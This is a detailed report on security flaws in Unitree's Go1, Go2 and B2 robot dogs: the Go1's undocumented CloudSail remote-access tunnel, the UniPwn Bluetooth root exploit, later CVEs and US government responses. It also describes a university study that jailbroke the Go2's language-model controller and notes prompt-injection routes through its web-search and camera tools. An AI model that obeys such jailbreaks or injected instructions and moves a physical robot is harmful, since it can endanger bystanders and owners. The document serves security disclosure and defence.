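# Unitree's Go1 and Go2 robot dogs: the hidden remote-access tunnel and the jailbreaking of a robot run by a language model

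## The robots, their users and the ways they take commands

Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Its robot dogs sell at consumer prices, and two findings about them have become a standard case in robot safety. In October 2024, a team at the University of Pennsylvania got a Unitree Go2, which takes spoken orders through a large language model (LLM), to carry out commands it normally refused. In March 2025, security researchers disclosed an undocumented remote-access connection in the older Go1.

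Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in August 2016. As a student in Shanghai, Wang had built a small quadruped for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, and prize money from a 2015 competition became the firm's first capital, Wang recalled in a talk translated by Geopolitechs. Unitree listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 19 August 2026. Its shares, offered at 150.8 yuan, opened at 1,100, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). According to the prospectus, the company has shipped more than 33,000 four-legged robots and holds nearly 60 percent of the world market. A flaw in one popular Unitree model can therefore affect a sizeable share of the robot dogs in use.

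### Three models

Unitree released the Go1 in June 2021 and unveiled the Go2 on 12 July 2023, as Robotics 24/7 reported. The company's announcement of the much larger B2 is dated 3 November 2023 and lists power inspection and emergency rescue among its uses (Unitree, 2023). The Go1 and Go2 each come in three versions: a basic Air, a Pro, and an Edu for people who want to program the robot.

| | Go1 | Go2 | B2 |
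|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $2,700 (Air), $3,500 (Pro), $8,500 (Edu) | $1,600 (Air), $2,800 (Pro), Edu on request | $100,000 (base) |
| Standing size | 64.5 × 28 × 40 cm | 70 × 31 × 40 cm | 110 × 45 × 64.5 cm |
| Weight with battery | 12 kg | about 15 kg | about 60 kg |
| Main sensors | one stereo depth camera (Air) or five; ultrasonic probes | lidar (laser ranging), wide-angle camera | lidar, two depth cameras, two optical cameras |
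| Intended buyers | consumers, teachers, developers | consumers, teachers, developers | industry and rescue services |

Most of these figures come from Unitree. Its product page gives the Go1's weight and the Air and Pro prices, while IEEE Spectrum reported the Edu price at launch. The Go2 column follows Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, as it stood in October 2024, and Unitree was still asking $2,800 in its online shop in April 2026. Unitree also publishes the B2's dimensions and sensors, but the price comes from *Unitree B2 quadruped designed for industrial inspection* (Oitzman, 2023).

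Unitree's figures are best treated with a little caution. In a datasheet for the Go1, the company introduces its description as "Partly exaggerated, but basically true", and the folded size given there differs from the one on the product page. The advertised top speed of 4.7 metres per second is a test result, and the Air reaches 2.5 metres per second in ordinary use.

### Who bought them

iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* compares the Go2's price with that of Boston Dynamics' Spot, the best-known robot dog, which starts at $75,000. A Go2 Pro costs less than $3,000. At that price, a university laboratory can buy one with a small grant, and a police force or army unit can try one without a large procurement programme or much worry about breaking it.

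The other half of the explanation, besides price, is that Unitree lets buyers program the robots. It publishes developer kits for the Go1, Go2 and B2 with which an owner's software can make the robot walk at a given speed or move a single joint. A project under Muhammad Hassan Tanveer at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, *The Voice-To-Text Implementation with ChatGPT in Unitree Go1 Programming*, used this access to connect a Go1 to ChatGPT and steer it by voice, a feature Unitree had not included in the Go1.

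Unitree's other market is households. In May 2026 the company opened a shop in central Beijing, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* recommends the Go2 for fetching parcels, carrying a backpack and playing outdoors with children.

Nottinghamshire Police in England ran a trial of a Go2. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), the Pennsylvania study, cites a report that the police department of Port St. Lucie, Florida, had acquired a robot dog. The study also cites accounts of the Go2 in active war zones and of owners who fitted it with guns and flamethrowers.

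Two military uses of robot dogs drew wide attention. In September 2023, US Marines attached an M72 anti-tank rocket launcher to a Go1 during training at Twentynine Palms, California. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle on its back during joint drills with Cambodia, and press reports identified it as a Go2. Unitree said that month that it does not sell to the People's Liberation Army.

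That statement is compatible with the footage, because anyone can order a Go2 from a web shop or a reseller, and Unitree has little control over where it goes next. In a notice on the product pages for all three models, Unitree calls the product a "civilian robot" and asks people to refrain from "dangerous modifications". The notice doesn't mention any technical limit on what a buyer can bolt to the robot's back.

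### The computers inside and the ways to reach them

A robot dog of this kind contains a small computer network. In the Go1, a four-core motion controller drives the twelve joints, and one or three additional computers process the camera images. They run Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. According to Unitree's datasheet, owners can plug a PC into the Ethernet port and exchange data with these computers directly. The Go2 has an eight-core processor in its Pro and Edu versions, and the Edu can carry an extra Nvidia computer. The B2 has one Intel computer for the robot's own functions and a second for the buyer's programs.

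Root access means full administrative control of a computer, in this case one inside the robot. An intruder with root access to the right computer can change the software that reads the cameras and moves the legs, and so no longer needs the app or the handset. The ordinary channels give less control, and each should have its own check on who is giving the commands.

The handset is the simplest way to give the robot commands. It is a two-stick controller for an operator who stands within sight of the robot. It is standard with the Go2 Edu and optional with the cheaper versions. The University of Melbourne's guide for staff and students lists it as good for manual driving only. The guide also lists a smaller remote that the robot follows when somebody carries it. Whoever holds the paired handset can operate the robot, which needs to verify only that the signal comes from that handset.

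According to Melbourne's guide, the phone app offers "full control", including driving, simple programming and routes between waypoints. The app is for the owner, and InDro Robotics' *Unitree GO App* describes how a new user registers an account, turns on Bluetooth and holds the phone near the robot to bind the two. After that, the account should prove the user's authority. In the Go2 manual, Unitree (2023) tells owners to contact its staff if they lose the account, which suggests that the company can determine who owns a robot.

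*Unitree Explore App*, one user's notes on Unitree's G1 humanoid, describes how the app also uses Bluetooth during set-up to send the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network, which the robot then joins. Only the owner should do this, and rarely more than once. Being nearby is weak proof of ownership, since Bluetooth passes through walls and reaches the pavement outside. A robot that accepts network settings this way should also require something a passer-by lacks, such as a code printed on its body.

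Weston Robot's *Go2 Robot Dog* (2024), a supplier's guide, describes several ways to connect to a Go2 once it is set up. The phone can join a hotspot that the robot broadcasts, or both can join the same Wi-Fi network. Owners use these local connections to control the robot at close range, and programmers can use them with a developer kit on the Edu version. The Wi-Fi password keeps strangers out, but guests and other devices in the house share the network, so the robot should still require each device to have its own credentials.

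When a user controls the robot from a distance, the phone and the robot are on different networks, and a server passes data between them. Weston Robot notes that this service costs money. Each new Go2 comes with 120 yuan of credit, which pays for data transfer and the language model. Once the credit runs out, the owner can connect only through the robot's hotspot. The Pro and Edu versions can also go online through a mobile-phone network. For these remote connections, the server should confirm that the person has logged in and that the robot belongs to that account. Unitree also uses the cloud to send software updates with the user's permission, and the robot should verify that an update comes from Unitree before installing it.

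This kind of remote access has to get past the firewall in a home or office router, which usually blocks incoming connections but allows outgoing ones. One common solution is a tunnel, a connection that a device opens to an outside relay service so that someone elsewhere can reach the device through the firewall. Relay services often recognise their customers by an API key, a secret string that the service accepts as proof of permission to use it. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key has the same powers as the customer, and if one key covers many robots, that person may be able to reach them all.

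A tunnel is an ordinary tool when the owner knows about it and can turn it off. The Go1's tunnel was undocumented, and the researchers who found it called it a backdoor, meaning a way into a device that the seller has not disclosed to its owner. Whether the word also implies intent is disputed in this case. Flaws like these usually receive a CVE number, which begins with the year and identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. They usually also receive a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which rates severity by how an attacker reaches the flaw and what it allows.

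### From a spoken order to a movement

Speech is the most unusual channel. Some of the Go2's voice functions work offline, but its conversational assistant, BenBen, depends on an outside language model. At the launch, New Atlas fairly described it as a GPT-enabled system that "writes code on the fly". This makes the Go2 an LLM-controlled robot, meaning that a language model turns spoken or written orders into actions.

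An owner gives BenBen an order by speaking into the phone app. "Give me a spin" is one of the sample orders that Unitree wrote into BenBen's instructions. Speech-recognition software turns the speech into text, which BenBen's software adds to the system prompt, the maker's standing instructions that the language model processes before the user's words. Both then go to the model over the internet.

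Unitree never published the system prompt, but Robey and colleagues extracted it from a Go2 and printed an English translation. In it, Unitree casts the model as a docile, lively robot dog, born on 29 May 2023, whose "father" is Unitree and whose "master" is the user. The prompt includes a warning that speech recognition may confuse words that sound alike. Its core is a list of functions, short named commands written in the programming language Python, each with a note on its use. Robey and colleagues count 24, including functions for walking, sitting down, rolling over, wagging the tail, taking a picture and switching obstacle avoidance on or off.

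For the spin, the model replies "Okay!" and adds a block of code that calls the turning function with an angle in degrees. The robot's software runs only the code block, and the motion controller works out how to move the twelve joints. To make the robot spin five times, the model has to write out the call repeatedly, because Unitree forbids loops in the code. The translated prompt contradicts itself on whether a left turn takes a plus or a minus sign, but for a full spin this changes only the direction. Robey and colleagues describe no step at which a person or a second program approves the code before the robot moves.

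BenBen can call only the functions on the fixed list. Unitree instructs the model to deflect requests for anything else with a joke and an offer to sing or dance. The model may combine the listed movements freely and may act unprompted to please its owner.

It is unclear which model does this work in 2026. In 2024, Robey and colleagues concluded that it was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, based on the feature's release date and the robot's own answers when they asked. The robot's answers are weak evidence because language models often misreport their own version, and the researchers claimed only reasonable certainty. Unitree promises a "GPT large model" on its app page, in a copy from August 2026, but gives no version there or on its product and shop pages. According to the product page, use varies by country or region, so Go2s in different places may query different models. The model runs on a remote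 server, so it could also be replaced without any visible change to the robot.

Unitree presumably intends BenBen for the owner and the owner's family. The app's login offers some protection, but the system prompt doesn't tell the model to check who is speaking, so the model treats anyone's words as its master's. The prompt also has no rule about dangerous orders. In a passage on the format of the code, Unitree does tell the model that "executing commands correctly has absolute priority". When BenBen refuses a harmful request, the refusal most likely comes from the safety training that the language model received from its developer, who trained it mainly as a chatbot.

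That leaves BenBen open to two kinds of manipulation. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words an input so that the model does something its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user, who may be innocent. The Pennsylvania team used jailbreaks. BenBen's design may also allow prompt injection, because Unitree gave the model a web-search tool and a function for answering questions about what the camera sees, and both can bring in text that a stranger wrote.

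## The undocumented tunnel in the Go1

The Go1's tunnel is a commercial remote-access program that Unitree installed on the robot without mentioning it in the documentation. It involves no language model. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, two security researchers known for exposing flaws in DJI's drones, found it while tinkering with their own Go1s. They published their findings in March 2025 in a report called *Unitree Go1: Who is speaking to my dog?* The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-2894.

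### How the connection worked

The program belongs to CloudSail, a service companies use to operate industrial equipment and other connected devices that are hard to reach from outside. The clearest technical summary is *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), the Texas group that issued the CVE number.

Accounts of the case use different names for the provider but are consistent. The researchers named Zhexi Technology, a Chinese company. Unitree calls it Zexi Cloud and says Shanghai Beirui has since bought it. Beirui is the Chinese name of Oray, which AHA! lists as the provider.

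The CloudSail client runs on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that handles part of the Go1's control. Start-up scripts launch the client when the owner switches the robot on. If a certain setting is on, the client then contacts unitree.com to check for an internet connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. If the robot is online, the client connects to CloudSail. The firewall lets this outgoing connection through, and the owner sees no permission request or other sign of it. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reports that the tunnel appears to have been enabled by default.

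From then on, anyone with a valid API key can call up a list that includes the robot. The list gives each robot's internet address, which usually reveals its network and rough location. The key holder can pick a robot that is online and ask CloudSail to open a tunnel to it, then use the tunnel to open the robot's web interface and watch its cameras live without logging in.

To take full control of the robot, a key holder also had to log in to its Raspberry Pi, which accepts remote logins. Unitree shipped the robots with the same simple username and password, so if the owner had never changed them, a key holder could log in and make the robot move. From the Raspberry Pi, an intruder could also contact laptops, printers and servers on the local network from behind the firewall. For a university or a company, that may be a more serious risk than losing control of the robot.

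CyberInsider reports that the Air, Pro and Edu versions all carried the same tunnel software. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), lists only one affected firmware build, whose name dates it to 11 May 2022. That is probably just the build the researchers examined. Unitree says it launched the tunnel service on 19 October 2021, four months after the Go1 went on sale, and describes the problem as affecting the Go1 series.

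### What the researchers demonstrated

Makris and Finisterre took the firmware apart and obtained a working API key. They told Axios that they then tested the tunnel on each other's robots (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). They also wrote a small program for managing the tunnels, which let them connect to any robot that was online. On 27 March 2025, a member of AHA! repeated the demonstration for the group on their behalf. A few days later, Unitree said that its own staff had reproduced the problem.

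The researchers also used the key to count the devices that had ever connected to CloudSail, and found 1,919 in its records. Most had Chinese internet addresses, but others had connected from company and university networks abroad, including those of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. A few had used Starlink, the satellite internet service, which suggests that they were being used outdoors or on the move. The 1,919 devices equal just under 6 percent of the 33,000 four-legged robots that Unitree reports having shipped. That total includes newer models without this tunnel, so the share of Go1s must be higher.

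These figures measure exposure, meaning that someone with the key could have reached a listed robot, such as one at MIT, while it was online. Axios wrote that the university robots "could have been vulnerable at some point", and nobody has published evidence that a stranger opened a tunnel to any of them. On 28 March 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the CVE entry, which recorded that a proof of concept existed, a step below active exploitation, and rated the technical impact as "total".

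Unitree wrote that "hackers" had used the key to change data and programs on users' machines and had compromised customers' privacy. Read literally, that is an admission of abuse, but it most likely refers to Makris and Finisterre. Unitree named no victim, date or number of robots, and the description matches what the two had shown on their own machines. The lack of evidence of abuse is only mildly reassuring, because the service ran for almost three and a half years and owners who didn't know about the tunnel had no reason to look for intruders in it.

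### From a public hint to a fix

Finisterre first raised the matter on 2 December 2023, in a post on X addressed to Unitree about a backdoor the researchers suspected but had not yet confirmed. Nothing visible followed until 21 March 2025, when the pair published their findings on X, GitHub and LinkedIn. They emailed Unitree on 22 March, and Cybernews covered the story on 24 March. The researchers asked AHA! for help with formal disclosure on 26 March, and the group published its advisory on 27 March.

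AHA! and Unitree date the fix differently. In AHA!'s timeline, Unitree "silently patched" the flaw on 23 March by cancelling the key. Unitree says it changed the key on 24 March and shut down the whole tunnel service on 29 March, two days after AHA!'s timeline ends. The one-day gap may only reflect the time difference. Hangzhou, where Unitree has its headquarters, is thirteen hours ahead of Austin in late March, so when it is the afternoon of 23 March in Austin, it is already 24 March in Hangzhou.

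Whether Unitree was slow to react depends on the starting date. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* counts from December 2023, when a social media post raised an unconfirmed suspicion, and concludes that the company reacted very late. That is a bit harsh, since such a post is easy to miss or dismiss. Unitree cancelled the key within two or three days of the full publication. The researchers had given it no private warning of the confirmed findings and emailed it only a day after going public. Still, Unitree knew that it had put CloudSail on the robots, so it could have checked the 2023 claim in minutes if anyone there had read the post.

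### How severe the flaw is

Press reports rated the flaw anywhere from "medium" to "critical". AHA! gave it a score of 6.1 in the text of its advisory, MITRE's entry lists 6.6, and Axios called it critical, a label that CVSS reserves for scores of 9.0 and above. Calculating the score resolves part of the disagreement. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, owns CVSS, and Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains how version 3.1 adds an impact score to an exploitability score.

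Impact covers the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. AHA! rated all three "high", and each of those ratings has a weight of 0.56:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability measures how easily an attacker can get in. AHA! entered four ratings: the attack comes over a network (0.85), its complexity is high (0.44), the attacker needs high privileges (0.27), and the victim doesn't have to do anything (0.85).

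Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.71

The sum is 6.58, which CVSS rounds up to 6.6. The Croatian security centre's entry, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), shows the same two parts, rounded to 5.9 and 0.7. AHA! gives a score of 6.1 with the same ratings, so that figure must be a mistake.

The impact score is close to the maximum, and what keeps the total down is the low exploitability. That in turn rests on two judgements, and the total changes a good deal if either of them changes:

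| Privileges needed | Attack complexity | Exploitability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (as published) | High (as published) | 0.71 | 6.6 | Medium |
| High | Low | 1.23 | 7.2 | High |
| None | High | 2.22 | 8.1 | High |
| None | Low | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |

AHA! doesn't explain its two judgements, but the only serious obstacle in its advisory is the API key. The key could count as a privilege, since whoever holds it already has an administrator's power over the tunnels. The attack itself would then be simple, because the researchers could use the key to connect to any robot that was online, and the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* describes low complexity as a case where the attacker "can expect repeatable success". This gives a score of 7.2. Alternatively, the attacker starts without the key and has to get hold of it first, which is the kind of preparation that makes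 complexity high. No privileges are then needed, and the score is 8.1. AHA! seems to have counted the key twice, and counting it only once, in either way, raises the flaw's rating from "medium" to "high".

The robot has to be online for the attack to work, but under FIRST's rules that doesn't justify the high complexity rating. According to FIRST's *User Guide*, an assessor should assume any reasonable configuration the attack requires, and connecting a robot to Wi-Fi is surely reasonable.

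The score of 9.8 applies if the key is no obstacle. Axios described the flaw roughly that way, writing that anyone who found the web interface for the tunnels could see the robots and, if they were online, their camera feeds. This is wrong for a stranger, who would also need the key, but about right for the companies that issue and manage it. The key does not protect an owner from Unitree, its cloud provider or a dishonest employee at either, because they already have it. CVSS has no input for whether a manufacturer should have this access.

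### Whether it was a backdoor

Unitree responded on 1 April 2025 in a statement that TechBullion published in full as *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The company accepted that the Go1 had a "cybersecurity vulnerability" but rejected the word backdoor. It said that a backdoor, unlike a vulnerability, involves concealment and intent, and it denied both. Makris and Finisterre wrote that "the mere presence of this service without letting the user know" is bad practice and can look malicious, whether or not anyone ever abused it.

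On concealment, Unitree argues that even a novice could log in to the robot with the default username and password and find the tunnel program among the other files. Unitree didn't disguise the program, but to find it an owner would have to open a terminal on a computer inside the robot, read through a directory of system files and recognise the name of a Chinese networking product. Few people who buy a robot dog will do that, and nothing in the documentation would have prompted them to. The well-known default login that Unitree offers as proof of openness also gave a key holder full control of the robot.

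Unitree also points to its published Remote Communication Service Agreement, which appeared on a website for the tunnel service and warned in article 2.5 of risks to stability and security. This is evidence that the company didn't treat the service as a secret. CyberInsider found the site defunct in March 2025, but a reader commented under the article that it was working again, with terms for what seemed to be an experimental service and then a payment page restricted to certain regions. The researchers had also seen the unfinished payment page and wondered whether it was "just an excuse" in case someone noticed the tunnel. The page can't have served as consent, because the client connected on robots whose owners had never visited it.

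Unitree also says that the Go1 is offline by default and connects only if the customer sets it up to do so. This is compatible with the researchers' findings, since the tunnel client needs an internet connection to work. But people connect a robot to the internet for many reasons, such as updating its software or downloading code for a research project. Unitree repeated the point in September 2025, when it said that customers have to authorise any connection manually, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). On the Go1, customers authorised only the Wi-Fi connection, and the tunnel then started without separate approval.

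Unitree says that the number of robots online was "very small", and the researchers' data support this. Only two of the 1,919 devices were active when they looked. Those two may even have been Makris and Finisterre's own Go1s, which they were testing at the time, though SecurityWeek doesn't say. The number was also low because Unitree had stopped making the Go1 about two years earlier, and many of the robots were presumably no longer in use. Two is the better measure of the risk in March 2025, but 1,919 is a better measure of how many owners had a tunnel running without their knowledge at some point since 2021.

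Unitree says that hackers obtained the key illegally, that the cloud provider issued, stored and checked it, and that its loss had nothing to do with Unitree's own security. CyberInsider writes that the researchers used a "recovered" key but doesn't say where they recovered it. Taking the key from the provider's servers would fit Unitree's account, but if it had been left in software on the robots, it would be hard to call this theft at all. Either way, Unitree chose a system in which one key gave access to every Go1 that was online. The company also says it changed the key itself within days, so it had at least some control over how the key was managed.

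Intent is the hardest part to judge. Unitree says the service was only for demonstrating remote control to customers, and several details fit an unfinished feature. The payment page was incomplete, and the researchers found remains of an older, inactive tunnel program on the robot, as if the developers had tried one product and switched to another. But the tunnel started automatically on robots all over the world, which fits less well, because a demonstration needs only a few robots and a paid service only has to run for customers who sign up. Makris and Finisterre asked why every robot enrolled automatically if the service was for China only, and Unitree didn't answer that in its statement.

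Makris told Axios that the pair couldn't say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or whether this was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The published findings don't show which it was, although John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, immediately called the tunnel intentional. Makris now seems to consider the question secondary. He said "both answers are equally bad" in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an article about the pair's later discovery of a Bluetooth flaw in newer models.

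AHA! officially classified the flaw as "Hidden Functionality", a standard category for functions that a maker leaves undocumented and that users have no obvious way to notice, whatever the motive. The Go1's tunnel clearly fits that category. It was also a backdoor, if the word means a way into a device that its owner was not told about. Nobody has shown that there was a plan to spy on or control the owner, which a stricter definition would require.

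Unitree says the Go2, the B2 and its humanoids never used this tunnel service. The researchers had worried that similar access might exist in the newer robots, but they demonstrated this flaw only in the Go1.

### What owners were advised to do

Unitree considers the matter closed because it shut the service down, and it does not ask owners to do anything. AHA! recommends disabling the CloudSail client on the robot anyway. The client still starts when the Go1 does, even after a key is cancelled, so access would return if anyone issued a new key and reopened the service.

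CyberInsider recommends changing the default login, but some of Unitree's own scripts rely on the original password, and heise online warns that the Go1 may not work properly once the owner changes it. Keeping the robot off any important network is therefore safer. Makris and Finisterre advised owners to take it off the network permanently and to look through their logs for signs of a break-in. Owners can check firewall logs and records of internet name lookups for connections to CloudSail. A match shows that the robot's tunnel client was running, but an owner would need further evidence to tell whether anyone had come in through the tunnel.

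## Later flaws in the Go2 and B2, and how governments responded

In its April 2025 statement, Unitree said that its newer robots had never used the tunnel and were more secure. The only evidence against the tunnel claim is one doubtful report from 2026, but the security claim was disproved in less than six months.

### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a group of flaws they called UniPwn. The flaws let anyone within Bluetooth range gain root access to a Go2, a B2, or a G1 or H1 humanoid. Makris and Finisterre had found them with Konstantin Severov, according to the main advisory, AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

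The attack uses the Bluetooth connection through which a robot receives its Wi-Fi details during set-up. The robot encrypts this connection, but every unit has the same key in its software, and Makris had posted that key on X in July. The robot then checks the caller's identity by looking for a fixed word in an encrypted message. That word is also the same on every robot, so anyone with the key can pass the check. Finally, the robot passes the network name and password to a program with root access without checking their contents, so it runs any commands an attacker has put in them.

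A hijacked robot can do all of this to other robots nearby. It has its own Bluetooth radio, and the key works on every other unit, so it can search for robots in range and take them over without human help. AHA! described a hypothetical attacker who seizes a robot that police have sent into a hostage situation, walks it back to the other robots and captures those too. The researchers' published demonstration only restarts the robot.

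Unitree's dogs and humanoids share the flaw because they share software. All Unitree firmware derives from the code of MIT's Cheetah robot, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

AHA! estimated the severity at 7.3, which again looks low. It assumed the attacker needs some privileges, although it calls this "somewhat misleading" in the same advisory because the identity check is so easy to pass. It also rated the effect on availability as "none", although a forced restart plainly affects availability. Correcting both ratings raises the score to 8.8.

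### Who knew, and whether Unitree fixed it

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. On 20 July, according to AHA!, Unitree told them that a fix might take years, and it stopped answering that month. Unitree had four months' notice before the full details came out, far more than in the Go1 case, although Makris published the key halfway through that period. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police about its Go2 but got no reply.

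On 29 September, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw.

No public source establishes which firmware version fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Go2 and B2 as vulnerable up to version 1.1.8 and the humanoids up to 1.4.4. Version 1.1.8 is also the last Go2 version that AHA! reports testing, so the listing does not show that 1.1.9 is safe. In August 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519*, an entry in a Russian security company's database, still listed no fixed version.

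*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives one hint of a fix. It describes installing the older firmware version 1.1.7 on a new Go2 to get in through UniPwn, which suggests that the newer firmware no longer allowed it, but this is too little evidence for owners to rely on. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network. Most owners may be unable to do even this, since Mayoral-Vilches adds that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

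### The flaws of 2026

Researchers disclosed four more flaws that affect the Go2 between February and October 2026:

| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker needs | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1442: robot accepts altered firmware as genuine | all current Unitree products as of 26 February 2026 | a way to get the altered update onto the robot | no fixed version known |
| CVE-2026-27509: code runs with root access | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the Edu | a place on the robot's network, no login; someone must then press a handset button | fixed in 1.1.13, but probably not on the Edu |
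| CVE-2026-27510: code runs on the robot | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | access to the Android app's stored data, or an owner who runs a malicious shared program | fixed in 1.1.13 |
| CVE-2026-115995: robot runs injected commands | Go2 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 | a network connection, no login; some action by the user | no confirmed fix |

The firmware flaw, CVE-2026-1442, is the most awkward of these because Unitree uses updates to fix everything else. Unitree encrypts its updates, but NVD (2026) explains that attackers can obtain the material needed to decrypt an update, change its contents and produce a package that the robot trusts. When the flaw was disclosed, there was no publicly documented way to do this without the owner's knowledge. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22294* lists no fixed version.

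Laflamme and a colleague found CVE-2026-27509 and CVE-2026-27510 on a Go2 they had bought together. In both demonstrations, they planted a program on the robot and linked it to a button on the handset, so that the owner would start it by pressing the button. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*, that link survives a restart. An attacker using CVE-2026-27510 may never need to come near the robot because, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179*, a malicious program in the app's community marketplace could attack any robot whose owner imports and runs it.

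Unitree handled these reports much better than it handled UniPwn. It answered Laflamme within a day, reproduced both flaws in less than a month and opened a security response centre on 19 November 2025. In February 2026 it released the version 1.1.13 patches and introduced stricter checks on marketplace programs. The one bad lapse came about a week after Laflamme shared a technical report only with Unitree, when a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted it on X. Laflamme believes the researcher made an honest mistake, but somebody had passed the report on without permission.

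Laflamme expects Unitree to leave CVE-2026-27509 unpatched on the Edu because of "the nature and requirements of that offering". A strict login would presumably interfere with buyers' own programs. Universities that own an Edu should therefore assume that anyone on the robot's network could control it.

CVE-2026-115995, dated 24 October 2026, has the highest score of the group, 9.4, but this is on the newer CVSS 4.0 scale and isn't directly comparable with the scores above. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) reports no known exploitation and leaves the fixed-version field blank. An unconfirmed, AI-generated recommendation in the same entry names version 1.1.11.5 as the fix.

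Bluetooth was also a problem on Unitree's humanoid robots. In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two ways to gain root access to the G1 Edu, one of them starting over Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree had fixed part of the problem in July, but no source confirmed a complete fix.

### Benn Jordan's claims

In May 2026, the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan published an investigation of a Unitree robot dog. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) summarises three security claims: that Jordan could run commands through the Wi-Fi password field, that he used an exploit for the Go1 tunnel flaw, and that he saw suspicious traffic to Chinese servers whenever the robot's software judged that nobody was watching.

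The Wi-Fi claim is credible because it closely matches UniPwn, which other researchers have documented in detail. If Jordan's robot had current firmware, the claim would also mean Unitree still hadn't fixed the flaw, but Posch doesn't give the firmware version.

The tunnel claim is doubtful. Posch doesn't name the model, but describes a lidar below the head, which fits the Go2 but not the Go1. A working tunnel on a Go2 would contradict Unitree's assurance of April 2025 and require a service that Unitree says it shut down a year earlier. A mix-up between CVE numbers seems more likely.

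Jordan's claim about the data traffic is partly supported. Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sends telemetry to servers in China without telling the owner, and that this could include sound, images and spatial data. The House Select Committee on China (2025) pointed out in a letter that Unitree's privacy policy also puts user data in China. It would therefore not be surprising if a Go2 contacted Chinese servers, but this evidence doesn't confirm the most serious part of Jordan's claim, that the robot waits until nobody is looking.

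### How these flaws differ from the Go1's tunnel

The tunnel worked from anywhere in the world, but it required the API key and a running service, so Unitree could close it for every robot at once. UniPwn has a range of perhaps tens of metres, but anyone can use it because the key is public. Since the attack needs no server or help from Unitree, the company can't switch it off centrally, and each robot stays vulnerable until it receives a working fix.

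For most owners, UniPwn is the more serious flaw, because a thief or prankster nearby could use it. It also looks more like carelessness than a plan, since a company that wanted secret access would be unlikely to choose a method open to any passer-by. Owners who distrust Unitree itself have more reason to worry about the tunnel. Its closure should reassure them only a little, because Unitree still supplies the robots' software updates and could gain access through one.

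### Washington's response

Moolenaar's committee, the US House Select Committee on China, took up the Go1's tunnel quickly. On 6 May 2025, it wrote to the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic devices for sale. The committee asked them to investigate Unitree and consider three measures:

- the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list
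- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it
- the FCC's Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security

Every member of the committee, from both parties, signed. Moolenaar was blunter in the House Select Committee on China's *Trojan Horse Tech* (2025), published the next day, where he called on the government to "ban and blacklist Unitree before it's too late".

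Much of the letter is about Unitree's links to the Chinese state and army, but the committee called remote access "perhaps the most urgent risk", citing the Go1's tunnel and the Pennsylvania jailbreak study. It wrote that Unitree robots in general came with the tunnel service and that the service connected them to Unitree's servers, but the researchers had shown neither. Unitree had also shut the service down by then. The committee had better evidence of where the robots were going. It cited US Army purchasing waivers for two Go1s in 2023 and a Go2 in 2024, and wrote that one vendor planned to place 100 robots in a state prison system.

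In December 2025, Moolenaar and three other Republicans asked the Pentagon to put Unitree and 16 other companies on the 1260H list, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion* (2025). The Defense Department published an updated list in February 2026, soon withdrew it, and reissued it in June with Unitree on it.

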